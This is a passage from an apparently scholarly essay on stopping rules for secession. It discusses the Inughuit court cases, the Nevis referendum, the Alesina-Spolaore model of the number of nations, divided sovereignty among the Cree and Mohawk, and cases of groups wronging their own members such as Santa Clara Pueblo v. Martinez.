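The strongest reply to Horowitz is that some secessions are much more dangerous than others. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, whereas Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia led to war. The Encyclopedia concludes that Buchanan's test suits dangerous cases but is too strict for safe ones, since it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them. Quebec would probably be one of the safer cases.

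Horowitz accepts partition by consent, as in Czechoslovakia, and occasionally by international action, but he doesn't want to call it a right. He argues that recognizing such a right would make governments even more reluctant to grant regions autonomy. Canada is a counterexample, because it accepts that a province may negotiate its secession and has remained a federation. His evidence comes mostly from poorer and more violent places, where the argument is more convincing.

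Horowitz would stop the regress at the existing state, preferably one with so many groups that none can dominate. He recommends electoral systems in which politicians need votes from outside their own group. But he concedes that few countries have adopted a full set of such measures and that politicians may have little reason to do so. His advice offers little help to a minority facing a hostile government today.

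### The Inughuit of northwest Greenland

The Inughuit, also known as the Thule Tribe, are a small Inuit group who traditionally lived by hunting and fishing. They had no contact with outsiders until 1818. Denmark added their district to its colony in Greenland in 1921 and let the United States build an air base there in 1951. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Hingitaq 53 and Others v. Denmark* (2006), officials told them on 25 May 1953 that they had to leave their village, Uummannaq, because the Americans wanted to expand the base. Within days, 26 families (116 people) left by dog sled over the sea ice. Most went to Qaanaaq, more than 100 kilometers north, and lived in tents until September.

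In 1996 an association called Hingitaq 53 ("the expelled of 1953") sued the Danish prime minister's office for compensation and the right to return and hunt in the whole district. Three years later Denmark's High Court ruled that the authorities had in effect expropriated the group's hunting grounds and homes. It awarded 500,000 kroner to the group, 25,000 to each person who had been an adult when expelled, and 15,000 to each who had been between 4 and 18. The court did not grant a right to return. The prime minister apologized.

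The Inughuit appealed, arguing that they were a distinct indigenous people under the International Labour Organization's 1989 convention. The convention covers two kinds of group:

- tribal peoples whose social, cultural and economic conditions set them apart from the rest of the country, and who live at least partly by their own customs or under special laws
- peoples descended from a region's inhabitants at the time of conquest or colonization, who retain "some or all" of their own social, economic, cultural and political institutions

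In November 2003 Denmark's Supreme Court decided unanimously that the Inughuit were neither a tribal people nor a distinct indigenous people under the International Labour Organization's Convention 169. The judges found that the Inughuit's living conditions at the time of the ruling were the same in all essential respects as those of other Greenlanders. They acknowledged that the Inughuit differed in language and saw themselves as a separate people, but did not think this changed the result. They also relied on Denmark's declaration, made when it ratified the convention and endorsed by the Greenland government, that it had only one indigenous people, the Inuit of Greenland. In 2001 an International Labour Organization committee, responding to a complaint from a Greenland trade union, had also found no basis for treating the Uummannaq community as a separate people.

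Under the convention, a people that had to move may return, where possible, once the reason for moving no longer exists. In February 2003 Denmark and the United States had agreed to separate the old village site from the base, but the Supreme Court held that the Inughuit could not use the right to return because they were not a distinct people. It upheld the compensation and left open whether they had been a people in 1953.

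The court's reasoning is open to criticism because "some or all" is a low bar and the judges gave little weight to the group's view of itself, which the convention makes a fundamental criterion. Judging by present conditions also favors the state, since a people that has lost its institutions under colonial rule may no longer qualify for protection. Nobody has shown that the 1953 move caused the similarities the court found. But the High Court had concluded that the Inughuit could be regarded as a tribal people at the time of the move, so the choice of date may have decided the case. *The Inughuit of Northwest Greenland* (Ngiviu, 2014) describes them as an unacknowledged indigenous people, and Binachon (2021) also treats them as a distinct community that still suffers the effects of colonization.

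The European Court of Human Rights rejected the group's application as inadmissible on 12 January 2006 without deciding whether the Inughuit were a people. The judges regarded the 1951 hunting restrictions and the 1953 move as completed acts, not continuing violations. The European Convention on Human Rights took effect for Denmark on 3 September 1953, just over three months after the families left, and its protection of property followed in 1954. The court could therefore review only the Danish judgments, and it found that the compensation struck a fair balance. In *Denial of justice*, a critique of the decision, Gismondi sees a similar obstacle at the UN Human Rights Committee, because Denmark accepted its jurisdiction only in 1972. International bodies existed above the Danish state, but the court could not consider the original wrong, and the committee probably could not either.

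Buchanan's test and the cultural one favor different groups. The Inughuit have a well-documented injustice, since Denmark admitted that the way it moved them was unlawful, but their cultural distinctness is disputed. Quebecers have a clearly distinct culture but no comparably documented injustice. Even so, Buchanan's test does not give the Inughuit a right to secede, which they never sought, because it is doubtful that moving 116 people once counts as a large-scale and persistent violation of human rights. Margalit and Raz would probably exclude them too, because their test covers only groups too large for most members to know one another. Only about 600 people joined the original lawsuit, and in a group not much larger than that, most members may know one another.

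The Cree have a treaty that names them and gives them their own institutions, which makes it much easier to show that they are a distinct people. Denmark, with the Greenland government's support, recognized the Greenlanders as one people, so the Inughuit had to prove their distinctness in the courts of a state that had already denied it. A government can therefore influence whether a group passes a cultural test through the institutions it allows the group to keep.

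The 2003 ruling applied a convention that was never meant to settle who has a right of self-determination, so it doesn't prevent the Inughuit from claiming to be a people with that right. But since 2009 a Danish law has recognized the people of Greenland as a people with a right of self-determination and left any decision on independence to them. If Greenland holds a vote on independence, the Inughuit can take part as Greenlanders, but the law gives them no separate say.

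## Stopping where a unit becomes too small to govern itself

A village can have a grievance and its own language, but it may not be able to run courts, a police force and a tax office. Some philosophers, including Beran, Philpott and Wellman, think this practical limit is the only one a right to secede needs. Their plebiscitary theories are among those that Speetzen and Wellman call choice theories in *Choice Theories of Secession*.

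According to Morris's review of Christopher Wellman's 2005 book (both are titled *A Theory of Secession*), Wellman holds that any group may leave a state if both it and the state it leaves will be "in a position to perform the requisite political functions". Wellman reasons in the book that states are valuable because of the work only they can do, such as securing a just peace. Moving a border is therefore permissible if neither the move nor its result interrupts that work. This rules out a secession that would produce two good governments after a civil war, because the war would interrupt that work.

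Buchanan starts from almost the same premises as Wellman but concludes that a just state may keep its territory. Wellman thinks that if two states would govern as well as one, the old state no longer has a reason to refuse secession.

Beran had allowed similar exceptions in 1984. A state could refuse independence to a group that was too small to take on the basic responsibilities of statehood, or one whose land was essential to the state's economy, culture or defense. Philpott cares more about how the new state would treat its people, and wants it to be at least as liberal and democratic as the old one.

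In the valley's argument against the region, the ability to govern is what justifies the claim. A region has that ability and a hamlet doesn't, so the regress ends somewhere between them. The condition about the remaining state, by contrast, can block a group of any size whose land contains something vital.

The wording of that condition would have mattered for the Cree. Under Beran's exception, Quebec could have called their land economically essential because of its dams, but Wellman's condition would have required Quebec to show that it couldn't maintain courts, police and public services without the north. That would have been hard for a province of seven million people that could buy power from its neighbors.

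The condition about the group itself hardly applied to the Cree, because they wanted to stay in an existing state. It also would not stop a Cree village from asking to join Quebec. A minimum size for new states limits only groups that want a new state, and many nested peoples do not want one.

Judging each claim separately also makes the outcome depend on the order of the claims. A country may lose one valley without harm, but losing forty might ruin it, so the early claimants can leave and the later ones have to stay, though their cases are otherwise the same.

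### How small a state can be

The Pacific island states of Nauru, independent since 1968, and Tuvalu, independent since 1978, each had around 10,000 people in the mid-1990s, while the Cree had about 12,000. Both later joined the United Nations, so a rule that excluded the Cree for their numbers alone would also have excluded two UN members.

Neither Nauru nor Tuvalu has an army, and both use the Australian dollar. If a state must perform every function itself, they fail Wellman's test, as do many larger countries. If it may hire or borrow what it lacks, a single Cree community of 1,300 could perhaps pass by paying a neighbor for judges and police. We therefore can't judge much from a group's population until we decide how much outside help the test allows.

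Outside help also depends on the neighbors. An independent Cree state would have needed roads, markets and hospitals in Quebec or Canada, and either could have made it unviable by withholding them. A test of viability can therefore favor a government that threatens to make leaving difficult.

Colonial powers also used this kind of test, often saying that their subjects weren't ready for self-government. The General Assembly rejected this argument in its 1960 declaration on colonies, declaring that inadequate preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Wellman can reply that some minimum is still necessary, because people without a working government lose the protections that make states worth having. That reply is reasonable for a territory facing collapse, but weaker for one that would merely be poorly run, as many existing states are.

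### Anguilla leaves, and Nevis falls short

These questions arose twice in the Caribbean islands of St Kitts, Nevis and Anguilla. Since 1882, according to *Saint Kitts and Nevis* (Lecours, 2026), Britain had governed them from St Kitts as a single colony. In February 1967 it gave them internal self-government as one unit. Anguilla, with about 6,000 people, rejected a government based in St Kitts. In May its people expelled the police, and in July they voted 1,813 to 5 to leave.

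In early 1969 Anguillans voted to become a republic. British troops landed that March and met no resistance, and Britain took over the administration. It formally separated Anguilla from St Kitts and Nevis in 1980, and those two islands became independent in 1983. Anguilla is still a British territory. Britain did most of the governing, so Anguilla never tested whether 6,000 people could run a state.

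Nevis became independent together with St Kitts, under a 1983 constitution that allows Nevis to secede. The Nevis Reformation Party, formed in 1970 to pursue secession, secured that clause. Nevis also has its own parliament and government, unlike St Kitts. Under the provisions that International IDEA's *Are referendum results binding* reproduces, changing the core of the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes on each island. Only Nevis votes on secession, so the larger island can't outvote it.

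Nevisians had long complained of neglect. In 1970 an overcrowded government ferry sank between the islands, killing 223 people, most of them from Nevis. In 1977 the Reformation Party organized an unofficial poll in which 4,193 people voted to secede and 14 voted against. In 1995 the Labour Party, which had never won a seat on Nevis, returned to power in the federation. It announced a federal office on Nevis and more central control of financial services, and the island's government started the secession procedure.

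On 10 August 1998, Nevis voted on whether to secede from St Kitts. The Independent put the population of Nevis at 9,000 and of St Kitts at 32,000. Secession won 61.7% of the vote, about five points short of the two-thirds required, so Nevis stayed in the federation.

Lecours reports that most people who voted No in 1998 supported the Reformation Party, which had originally wanted the secession clause. By then a rival party, the Concerned Citizens Movement, governed Nevis and had called the vote. In a place that small, he argues, party loyalties are personal, and people find it hard to support a rival's project. The 61.7% Yes vote is therefore probably a poor measure of how many Nevisians wanted their own state, and it could be too low.

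No second vote has followed the one in 1998, when the two-thirds rule decided the result. Lecours thinks this high threshold discourages another vote, but he gives more weight to other changes. A generation has grown up with a Nevis government, federal politicians have treated that government with more respect, and both islands now depend largely on tourism, offshore finance and the sale of citizenship.

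Nevis had about as many people as Tuvalu, and St Kitts could have carried on alone, so Nevis passed Wellman's test. It stayed in the federation because of a voting rule unrelated to its ability to govern, not because it was too small.

### What a two-thirds rule does

The case for a supermajority is that secession is hard to undo, so a narrow majority on a single day shouldn't be enough to approve it. Ethiopia's two-thirds rule for councils and Margalit and Raz's requirement of an overwhelming majority are similar safeguards.

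With 61.7% in favor, independence would have put 38.3% of voters in a state they had rejected, but staying did the same to the 61.7% who voted to leave.

A supermajority rule doesn't end the regress either. In the province of 100 voters, where 56 wanted to leave, a two-thirds rule stops the province from leaving, but districts A (24 to 6) and B (20 to 10) would each qualify on their own. Voters in small places often agree more than voters in large ones, as they did in Anguilla, so a high threshold can give separatists a reason to ask for a smaller territory.

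Requiring a supermajority also removes the guarantee, which simple majorities provide, that splitting a unit never adds dissenters. Suppose leaving takes a two-thirds vote, and two towns vote 36–14 and 32–18 to leave. If their votes are counted together, 68% favor leaving, so both towns leave, with 32 dissenters. If the votes are counted separately, the first town leaves with 14 dissenters, but the second, at 64%, has to stay against the wishes of 32 people, which makes 46 dissenters in all.

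### The price of a government

The question of how small is too small may have an economic answer. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked how many states there would be if people weighed the savings of a large state against the trouble of sharing it with people who want different things. The savings come from public goods such as courts or a currency, which cost less per person when more people pay for them.

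They imagined the world as a line from 0 to 1, with people living evenly along it. Each state is a stretch of the line with one government, which costs a fixed amount *k* however many people it serves. A person's position on the line stands for both where they live and what they want from government, so someone far from the capital in miles also disagrees with it more. In the notation of Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, a person with income *y* who pays tax *t* and lives at distance *l* from the government has a well-being of

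*g*(1 − *a·l*) + *y* − *t*

Here *g* is the value of a government at zero distance, and *a* is how fast that value falls with distance. Their product, *ga*, measures how much distance reduces the value of government.

The best size for a state follows in a few steps:

1. A state covering a share *s* of the line has the same share of the population, so each resident pays *k*/*s* in tax.
2. With the government in the middle, residents live between 0 and *s*/2 away from it. The average distance is *s*/4, and the average loss from distance is *ga·s*/4.
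3. The average burden is therefore *ga·s*/4 + *k*/*s*. As the state grows, distance costs more and tax costs less.
4. The burden is smallest where these two effects cancel, at *ga*/4 = *k*/*s*², which gives *s* = 2√(*k*/*ga*).
5. The line has length 1, so the efficient number of states is 1/*s*, or ½√(*ga*/*k*).

If *ga* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, the best state covers a fifth of the line, so there are 5 states. Each resident bears 0.05 in tax and, on average, 0.05 in distance.

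### Why votes produce too many states

Alesina and Spolaore found that voting leads to a different number, √(*ga*/2*k*), which in the example is about 7. They call a number of states stable if no proposal to add or remove one would pass. Several assumptions lie behind the formula:

- Everyone in a state pays the same tax, however far they live from the government.
- Nobody moves house. People change states only when a border moves.
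- Someone living on a border can choose either side.
- Each state picks the location of its government by majority vote after the borders are set, which puts it in the middle.
- A change in the number of states needs a majority in every state it affects.

Adding states one at a time, with the borders redrawn each time so that all the states are equal, shows where the extra states come from. With *k* = 0.01, each new government adds 0.01 to everyone's tax but brings people closer to their government on average. In every existing state, half the residents get at least twice the average gain in closeness, while many of the others end up farther away than before.

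| Change | Extra tax for each person | Average gain from a closer government | Gain that half the voters reach or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 states | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 5 to 6 states | 0.010 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 6 to 7 states | 0.010 | 0.0060 | 0.0119 |
| 7 to 8 states | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.0089 |

The sixth state isn't worth its cost, since the average gain of 0.0083 is less than the tax of 0.010. It passes anyway because half the voters gain at least 0.0167 and all votes count equally. The seventh passes for the same reason, and the eighth fails.

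The stable number of states is always about 41% higher than the efficient number, whatever government costs, but the extra burden on voters is smaller. With 7 states the average burden is about 0.106, roughly 6% more than the 0.100 with 5.

If government becomes 100 times cheaper, with *k* = 0.0001, the efficient number of states rises to 50 and the stable number to about 71. An efficient state then covers 2% of the line instead of 20%. So the cost of government does set a minimum size for states, which gives the viability condition a basis other than a philosopher's judgment. Anything that cut the cost of administration, including AI, would lower that minimum, though less than proportionally, since a hundredfold saving makes states only ten times smaller.

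Free trade also lowers the minimum size for self-government, because a small state that can sell abroad isn't limited to its home market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, conclude that under free trade even relatively small cultural or linguistic groups can benefit from forming their own states. Nevis fits this, since its tourism and offshore finance both depend on customers from abroad.

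In principle, lower taxes for people far from the capital could persuade them to stay and prevent the extra states. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains why governments seldom manage it. Nobody can measure how much a region dislikes its government, and the region has reason to exaggerate. The money might have to go from poor regions to rich ones. A government can also break its promise once the region has given up its chance to leave. Italy partly solved this last problem in its German-speaking province of Bolzano by signing a 1971 treaty with Austria that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. The treaty rights of the Cree served a similar purpose, with Canada in Austria's role.

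### What the model leaves out

The result that votes create too many states depends heavily on the assumption that people are spread evenly along the line. Radax recalculated the model by computer for many uneven populations, and in most of them the result became ambiguous or reversed. In one example, where people crowd toward one end, the efficient number of states was three and the stable number was two. People near the border of the crowded state preferred to join it because its taxes were lower and its capital nearer. The middle state shrank as they left, until it disappeared. Berg and Kim (2016) also find that there can be too few countries or too many.

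There is some evidence of too much division at the local level. Spolaore cites a study that found Japan had too many municipalities, judged by the cost of their services. He also notes that smaller countries tend to spend a larger share of national income on government, as the fixed cost implies. But nobody has measured *k* or *ga* for real states, so we can't use the model to tell whether a people of 12,000 is above the minimum size.

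The 1997 model does not include war. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore 2000) adds the chance *p* that a meeting between people from two states ends in conflict, with a stake of *e* for each person. The stable number of states becomes √((*g* − *pe*)/2*K*), where *g* replaces *ga* and *K* is the fixed cost. With *g* = 1 and *K* = 0.01, there are about 7 states in peace and 5 when *pe* = 0.5. Larger states spend less per person on defense and have fewer foreigners to fight. This fits the small size of Nauru and Tuvalu, which became independent in a region where nobody was likely to invade them. States can be smaller in peaceful places, so a group's right to leave would depend partly on how dangerous its region is.

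Identity fits the model badly. In the model, opinions change gradually along a line, so neighbors nearly always agree, and any group of like-minded people has a territory of its own. Real neighbors often disagree about independence. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, defends treating identity as one cost among others, on the grounds that most people would give up some independence for enough money, or some money for enough independence. That is plausible for many voters, though Coon Come told Quebec that how well it would treat the Cree was beside the point. The model also holds identities fixed, but they can change after a border is drawn. Younger Nevisians, for example, seem less attached to the old quarrel with St Kitts than their parents were.

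The line in the model also has no dams, mines or ports, so no stretch of it is worth more than another. A real region with valuable land has an extra reason to leave, because it could stop sharing the revenue, and its state has an extra reason to refuse. Twelve thousand people could also pay for a much better government with the James Bay dams than without them. But a resource can run out. Phosphate made Nauru one of the richest countries per person in the 1970s, and after most of the deposits were gone, its government came to rely heavily on money from Australia.

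## Dividing authority between levels instead of choosing one

Each stopping rule so far gives one group, such as a province, a commune or a people with a grievance, the right to decide which state its land belongs to. This assumes that a single level of government must have the final say over everything in a territory. If several levels can each hold part of that authority, the region and the valley don't have to fight over all of it. The region could run the schools and the valley its forests, while the country kept the army and the currency.

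### Pogge's dispersal of sovereignty

The German philosopher Thomas Pogge called for a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty" in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992). He wanted to spread government authority and people's loyalties over several nested territorial units, from the neighborhood up to the world, with none dominant. Peoples inside peoples were not his main concern. He expected the change to reduce war, oppression and severe poverty, and to help democracy and the environment.

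In the province of 100 voters, dividing authority could give a majority what it wants on each subject. Suppose all 56 people who voted to leave want the province to run its own schools, but only 26 of them also want it to have its own army. The other 30 care more about the schools than the army. The 44 who voted to stay want the country to run both. A single vote on independence passes by 56 to 44 and gives the province an army that 74 voters don't want. If people vote on each subject separately, the province gets the schools by 56 to 44 and the country keeps the army by 74 to 26.

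Pogge still lets people vote on which units to belong to. Under his principles, the people of any connected territory of reasonable shape may join a neighboring unit that accepts them, or form a new one if there are enough of them, as long as the unit they leave remains viable. Smaller groups inside the new unit may then opt out in the same way. This is close to Beran's repeated votes, so the regress remains. But each vote decides less, because a valley that changes provinces changes only one of the governments above it, as Moutier did.

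The traditional objection to dividing authority, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is that a legal order needs one authority that nobody can overrule. If two governments both claimed the last word, people would not know whom to obey when the governments disagreed. Immanuel Kant also thought sovereignty could not be divided. Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, calls this belief unsound and points to the European Union, whose members share powers with common institutions.

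Mikalsen (2019) defends sovereignty on broadly Kantian grounds. He argues that people are safe from one another's arbitrary choices only where public institutions can enforce common rules, and that a state's right to non-intervention is a necessary counterpart of its citizens' rights. This is a good argument that people need enforceable law where they live, but that law can come from more than one government, as it does in federations.

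### Self-determination as freedom from domination

Pogge starts from individuals, whereas the American political theorist Iris Marion Young started from peoples and asked what their self-determination is supposed to protect them from. In *Self-determination as non-domination*, Young (2005) finds two faults with the usual view that a people is self-determining if it controls a sphere in which no outsider may interfere.

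A strong neighbor can dominate a weak one without interfering. The United States seldom intervenes in Mexico's internal affairs, she writes, but the U.S. government and U.S. companies limit what Mexico can do. A rule against interference also protects whoever holds power inside the group, including a majority that mistreats a minority or men who dominate women.

Young argues instead that a people should be able to set and pursue its own aims without others dominating it. Outsiders should normally not interfere, but they may do so to prevent one people from dominating another, or some members of a people from dominating the rest. Peoples who affect one another must also belong to a joint body in which they have equal status and can settle their conflicts. If a people is too poor to use its autonomy, the others should help pay for its government.

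Her concept explains the Cree complaint of 1995 better than non-interference does. Quebec could have taken the Cree out of Canada without interfering with any Cree council or school, but they would then have depended on one government instead of two.

Young calls this system federalism, but she means something looser than the United States or Germany. The units can be as small as a neighborhood, hold land in separate pieces, have different powers, and deal with one another directly. She takes Indigenous peoples as her model because most claim self-determination without seeking a state and they often live in small areas among other people. As an example, she imagines a federation of many Jewish and Palestinian units in Israel and the Palestinian territories, which she offers as an ideal to guide thinking, not as a peace plan.

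Scattered units help where villages or neighborhoods differ, but they can't separate people in the same apartment building. Groups might also refuse to settle for so little. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* argues that Young was inconsistent in supporting group autonomy while rejecting nationalism. A people that needs autonomy to escape domination may conclude that only a state will be enough, and Young's reply depends on the joint body treating that people as an equal.

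### Nested sovereignty among the Mohawk

Pogge and Young describe arrangements that all the parties would accept. The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson describes a division of authority that already exists, although the parties have never agreed on it. Her *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014) is about Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk reserve near Montreal. The border between Canada and the United States runs through the territory of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, confederacy, to which the Mohawk belong. Many Mohawk refuse Canadian or American citizenship, and some also refuse to vote in federal elections.

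Simpson argues that one sovereign political order can exist inside another, though with great tension over jurisdiction and legitimacy. As Murarka's (2021) review summarizes it, Mohawks can be nationals of a sovereign Mohawk nation and also hold rights and protections under the Canadian state. This differs from ordinary federalism because the Mohawk do not regard their authority as granted by Canada.

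Kahnawà:ke is good evidence that two claims to sovereignty can coexist for generations without either side giving way, but weaker evidence that they can coexist peacefully. In 1990 a plan to extend a golf course onto land that Mohawks claimed at nearby Kanesatake led to a 78-day armed standoff, during which people from Kahnawà:ke blocked a bridge to Montreal.

### The regional government in northern Quebec

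In 2012 Premier Jean Charest of Quebec and Grand Chief Matthew Coon Come signed the *Agreement on Governance in the Eeyou Istchee James Bay Territory* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2012), which they called a "nation-to-nation agreement". It divided authority using the three categories of land from the 1975 Agreement. Cree communities already had their own councils on Category I land. The Cree Nation Government, which acts for all of them, gained planning and municipal powers on Category II land. On Category III land, by far the largest area, a new regional government would seat Cree residents together with non-Cree residents, known as Jamésiens. Cree Nation Government (2025) describes the regional government as a kind of "joint venture".

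The Parti Québécois was back in office by the time the law to create it came before the legislature, so a government that wanted independence for Quebec carried it through. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *An Act establishing the Eeyou Istchee James Bay Regional Government* (2013) contains these rules:

- The council has 22 members. Eleven are Cree: the head of the Cree Nation Government and ten others whom its council selects. A Quebec minister selects the other 11 from the councils of four towns and from the area's other non-Cree residents.
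- Each side has 22 votes. Every Cree member casts two, and the minister distributes the Jamésien votes, partly by population.
- The two sides take turns holding the chair, for two years at a time.
- A meeting needs at least six members from each side.
- Budgets, land-use plans and some other decisions need two-thirds of the votes on each side, including votes from at least three communities on each side.

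A budget needs two-thirds of the 22 votes, or at least 15. Four Cree members can block one by themselves, since they hold eight votes and only 14 would remain. A large enough Jamésien minority can do the same. Under the 2012 agreement, a tied vote counts as a no. These rules protect each side from the other, but they also let a small part of either side stop a decision that nearly everyone else wants.

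The Cree and the Jamésiens have equal votes under an agreement between the Cree and Quebec. It set parity for the first ten years, and after that until the Cree and Quebec settle on a formula based on population. The regional government replaced a municipality on 1 January 2014, so the ten years are over, but parity still holds unless the two parties have since agreed on a formula. A witness before a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, put the population at about 20,000 Cree and 17,000 Jamésiens. Strictly proportional votes would split about 24 to 20 in favor of the Cree. The Jamésiens, who might lose votes, are not a party to the agreement on the formula.

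The agreement also gives other peoples a say. The regional government cannot act on land north of the 55th parallel unless the Cree reach an agreement with the Inuit. The Cree must reach agreements with the Innu, Atikamekw or Algonquins, depending on the area, before the government's territory can expand east or south to match the Cree hunting grounds. Young recommends this kind of direct dealing between units, and it suits overlapping territories much better than a vote does. A single community has some protection too, because the regional government can take over a task there only if every member of the community's council asks it to.

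A dispute about moose shows how the arrangement works in practice. Sport hunting in one large zone of the territory has been closed since 2022 because the herd had declined. A survey later found that the herd had doubled to 2,060 (Planète 93.5, *Accord jamésien-cri sur la zone 17 !*, 2026). In October 2026 the Cree and Jamésiens agreed at the regional government to reopen the hunt gradually from the autumn of 2027, starting with local residents. They did not have to decide whose land it was to do so. The regional government's chair, Guy Lafrenière, said in Tremblay's *Les Jamésiens pourraient retrouver le droit de chasser en 2027* (2026) that getting the two groups to agree had been the main difficulty. The agreement is only a proposal, which a joint committee on hunting and fishing must review before the Quebec government decides.

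Quebec keeps final authority in other ways too. Category III land remains public land under Quebec law. If the council is unable to run its affairs for more than 30 days, a provincial commission may take control, provided a court confirms the decision. A Quebec minister who draws up a land-use plan for Category II land must listen to Cree objections through a series of steps with time limits totaling 330 days, but may then submit the plan for approval unchanged. A critic could fairly call the whole system a generous form of local government.

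In the preamble to the Cree Nation Government's *Constitution of the Cree Nation of Eeyou Istchee* (2018), the Cree present their agreements with other governments as an exercise of their right to self-determination. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that a people may choose to merge with another state, so a people may presumably also choose to share power with one. But the Cree chose from a weak position, since Quebec already governed the land.

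Two governments can also hold authority over the same place. In December 2026 the Cree and Canada agreed to protect about 26,000 square kilometers of eastern James Bay, as NetNewsLedger's *Cree Nation and Canada establish protected area in eastern James Bay* (2026) reports. The area will be both a federal marine conservation area under federal law and an Indigenous protected area, for which the Cree Nation Government will decide the protections. Federal authorities keep their powers over shipping and fisheries. The announcement did not cover what happens if Cree and federal rules conflict.

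### The Nunavik vote of 2011

The Inuit of Nunavik, the part of Quebec north of the Cree, turned down a different plan. Separate public bodies there run municipal services, schools and health care. Inuit leaders had negotiated an agreement with Quebec and Canada to merge these bodies into one Nunavik Regional Government with an elected assembly, under the authority of Quebec's legislature. All residents could have voted and stood for office, but the Inuit would have been a large majority. In a referendum in April 2011, about two-thirds of voters said no.

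The plan would have combined powers that the Inuit already exercised through several bodies. By rejecting it, voters kept those powers divided by subject, so the result was less of a setback for shared authority than it may seem. Opponents worried about what would happen to the schools, the Inuit language and Inuit culture, and some thought the new government would have too little power of its own. As with the Cree ballot of 1995, a No vote could mean different things, and here it came both from people who wanted more autonomy and from people who wanted no change.

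### Who settles conflicts between levels

Levels that share authority will disagree about who may do what. Young accepts this and wants a common government to apply the federal constitution and rule on disputes about its meaning. That government would have the final say on everyone's powers, including its own, which would make it the top level that the proposal was meant to avoid.

The usual defense is that this top level can be very limited. A court that only decides whether schools belong to the region or the valley doesn't run any schools. This defense is correct but incomplete, and it answers Hobbes better than denying that a final authority exists. Somebody still has to choose the judges, and the valley and the region will disagree about how. Giving each unit an equal say favors the smallest units, while giving each person an equal say favors the largest. Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025),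 in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self-determination*, hold that Indigenous self-determination includes both autonomy over internal affairs and participation in the wider society. On their view, a people should have its own government and seats in the bodies above it, but this doesn't settle how many seats.

The European Union, Pogge's example, has never fully settled which level has final authority. Its Court of Justice claims the last word on European law, but Germany's constitutional court claims the right to check whether European institutions have exceeded their powers. In May 2020 the German judges refused to follow a European ruling on the central bank's bond purchases. The European Commission started proceedings against Germany the next year and dropped them within months. So two courts can both claim the last word for a long time if the governments behind them would lose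 more from a break than from living with the ambiguity, a reason for patience that was weaker for Canada and the Mohawk in 1990.

Secession removes this shared interest in living with ambiguity. In 1995 the Cree and Quebec disagreed about which country's courts should settle their dispute, and no division of powers under either country's courts could have decided that. If Quebec became independent today, the regional government could keep the same 44 votes, but only Quebec's institutions would have authority over it. Dividing authority makes leaving less urgent for a people and can reduce what they lose if others leave, but the Cree would still need to know which country they belonged to.

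### When a group wrongs its own members

A self-governing people can use its authority against people inside it. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and in 1941 she married a Navajo man. A 1939 tribal rule gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the Pueblo, but they could not vote there, and if she died they would have no right to stay or to inherit her home. She and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 federal law that requires tribes to give people equal protection.

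In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the United States Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the rule was discriminatory. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the 1968 law did not let people sue tribal officials in federal court over such a rule. A federal court could intervene only if the tribe was detaining someone, so Martinez had to seek a remedy within the tribe. Justice Byron White dissented because she would have to complain to the same authorities that had made the rule.

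Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 because she married a non-Indian man. Under Canada's Indian Act, a man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status. When her marriage ended, Lovelace had no right to live on the reserve, and she complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the committee said it could not rule on the loss of status itself, because the Covenant took effect for Canada only in 1976, but it found that the consequences were continuing. Article 27 gives members of minorities the right to enjoy their culture with the rest of their group, and the committee found that Lovelace could do so only at Tobique. It concluded that Canada had violated the Covenant, because keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. Parliament changed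 the law in 1985.

The committee was willing to consider continuing effects, which helped Lovelace. The European Court of Human Rights later declined to do the same for the Inughuit. Lovelace's case is not an exact counterpart to Martinez's, though, because Canada imposed the rule that excluded her, whereas Santa Clara made its own. Her case is therefore better evidence against letting a state decide who belongs to a people than against letting the people decide.

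Kahnawà:ke has faced the same problem over one of its own rules. In 1981 its council decided that members who married non-Indigenous people could no longer live there. In 2018 a Quebec Superior Court judge found this discriminatory under the Canadian Charter. Someone who accepts Simpson's account of Mohawk sovereignty can agree that the rule was unfair and still deny that a Quebec judge had the authority to rule on it.

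Young would allow outsiders to intervene when a people dominates some of its members, through a process in which the peoples themselves take part. Other writers deny that there is a conflict to resolve. Holder, in *Self-determination as a basic human right*, finds that the draft of the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples treated the rights of peoples and of individuals as necessary to each other. Kuokkanen (2026), in *Indigenous Gender Justice and Self Determination*, also regards gender justice as a condition of Indigenous self-determination. By this reasoning, the women of Santa Clara were part of the people whose self-determination was at stake, so a rule against them could not simply count as the people's choice. I find this convincing as an account of what self-determination should mean, but a court would still have to decide who speaks for the people when its members disagree.

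### A right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has an answer that needs no such judge. He denies that groups have rights as groups. In his view, a community has authority over its members because they go along with it, and it may live by rules that outsiders find unjust, as long as every member is free to leave and a wider society is willing to take in those who do. Cardona Gomez places him among the defenders of self-determination as non-interference. Kukathas relies on the right to leave instead of the intervention that Young allows.

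This also ends the regress at the individual person. A person who leaves takes no land, unlike the groups in Beran's repeated votes, so no border has to move.

Critics answer that a formal right to leave may do little for the people who need it most. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued that girls in strict communities often get less schooling, marry early and learn to imagine no other life, so they are less able to leave than the men who make the rules. A person who leaves may also lose home, land and family. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns everything in common, had expelled members who joined another church. They asked for a share of its property, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were not entitled to any.

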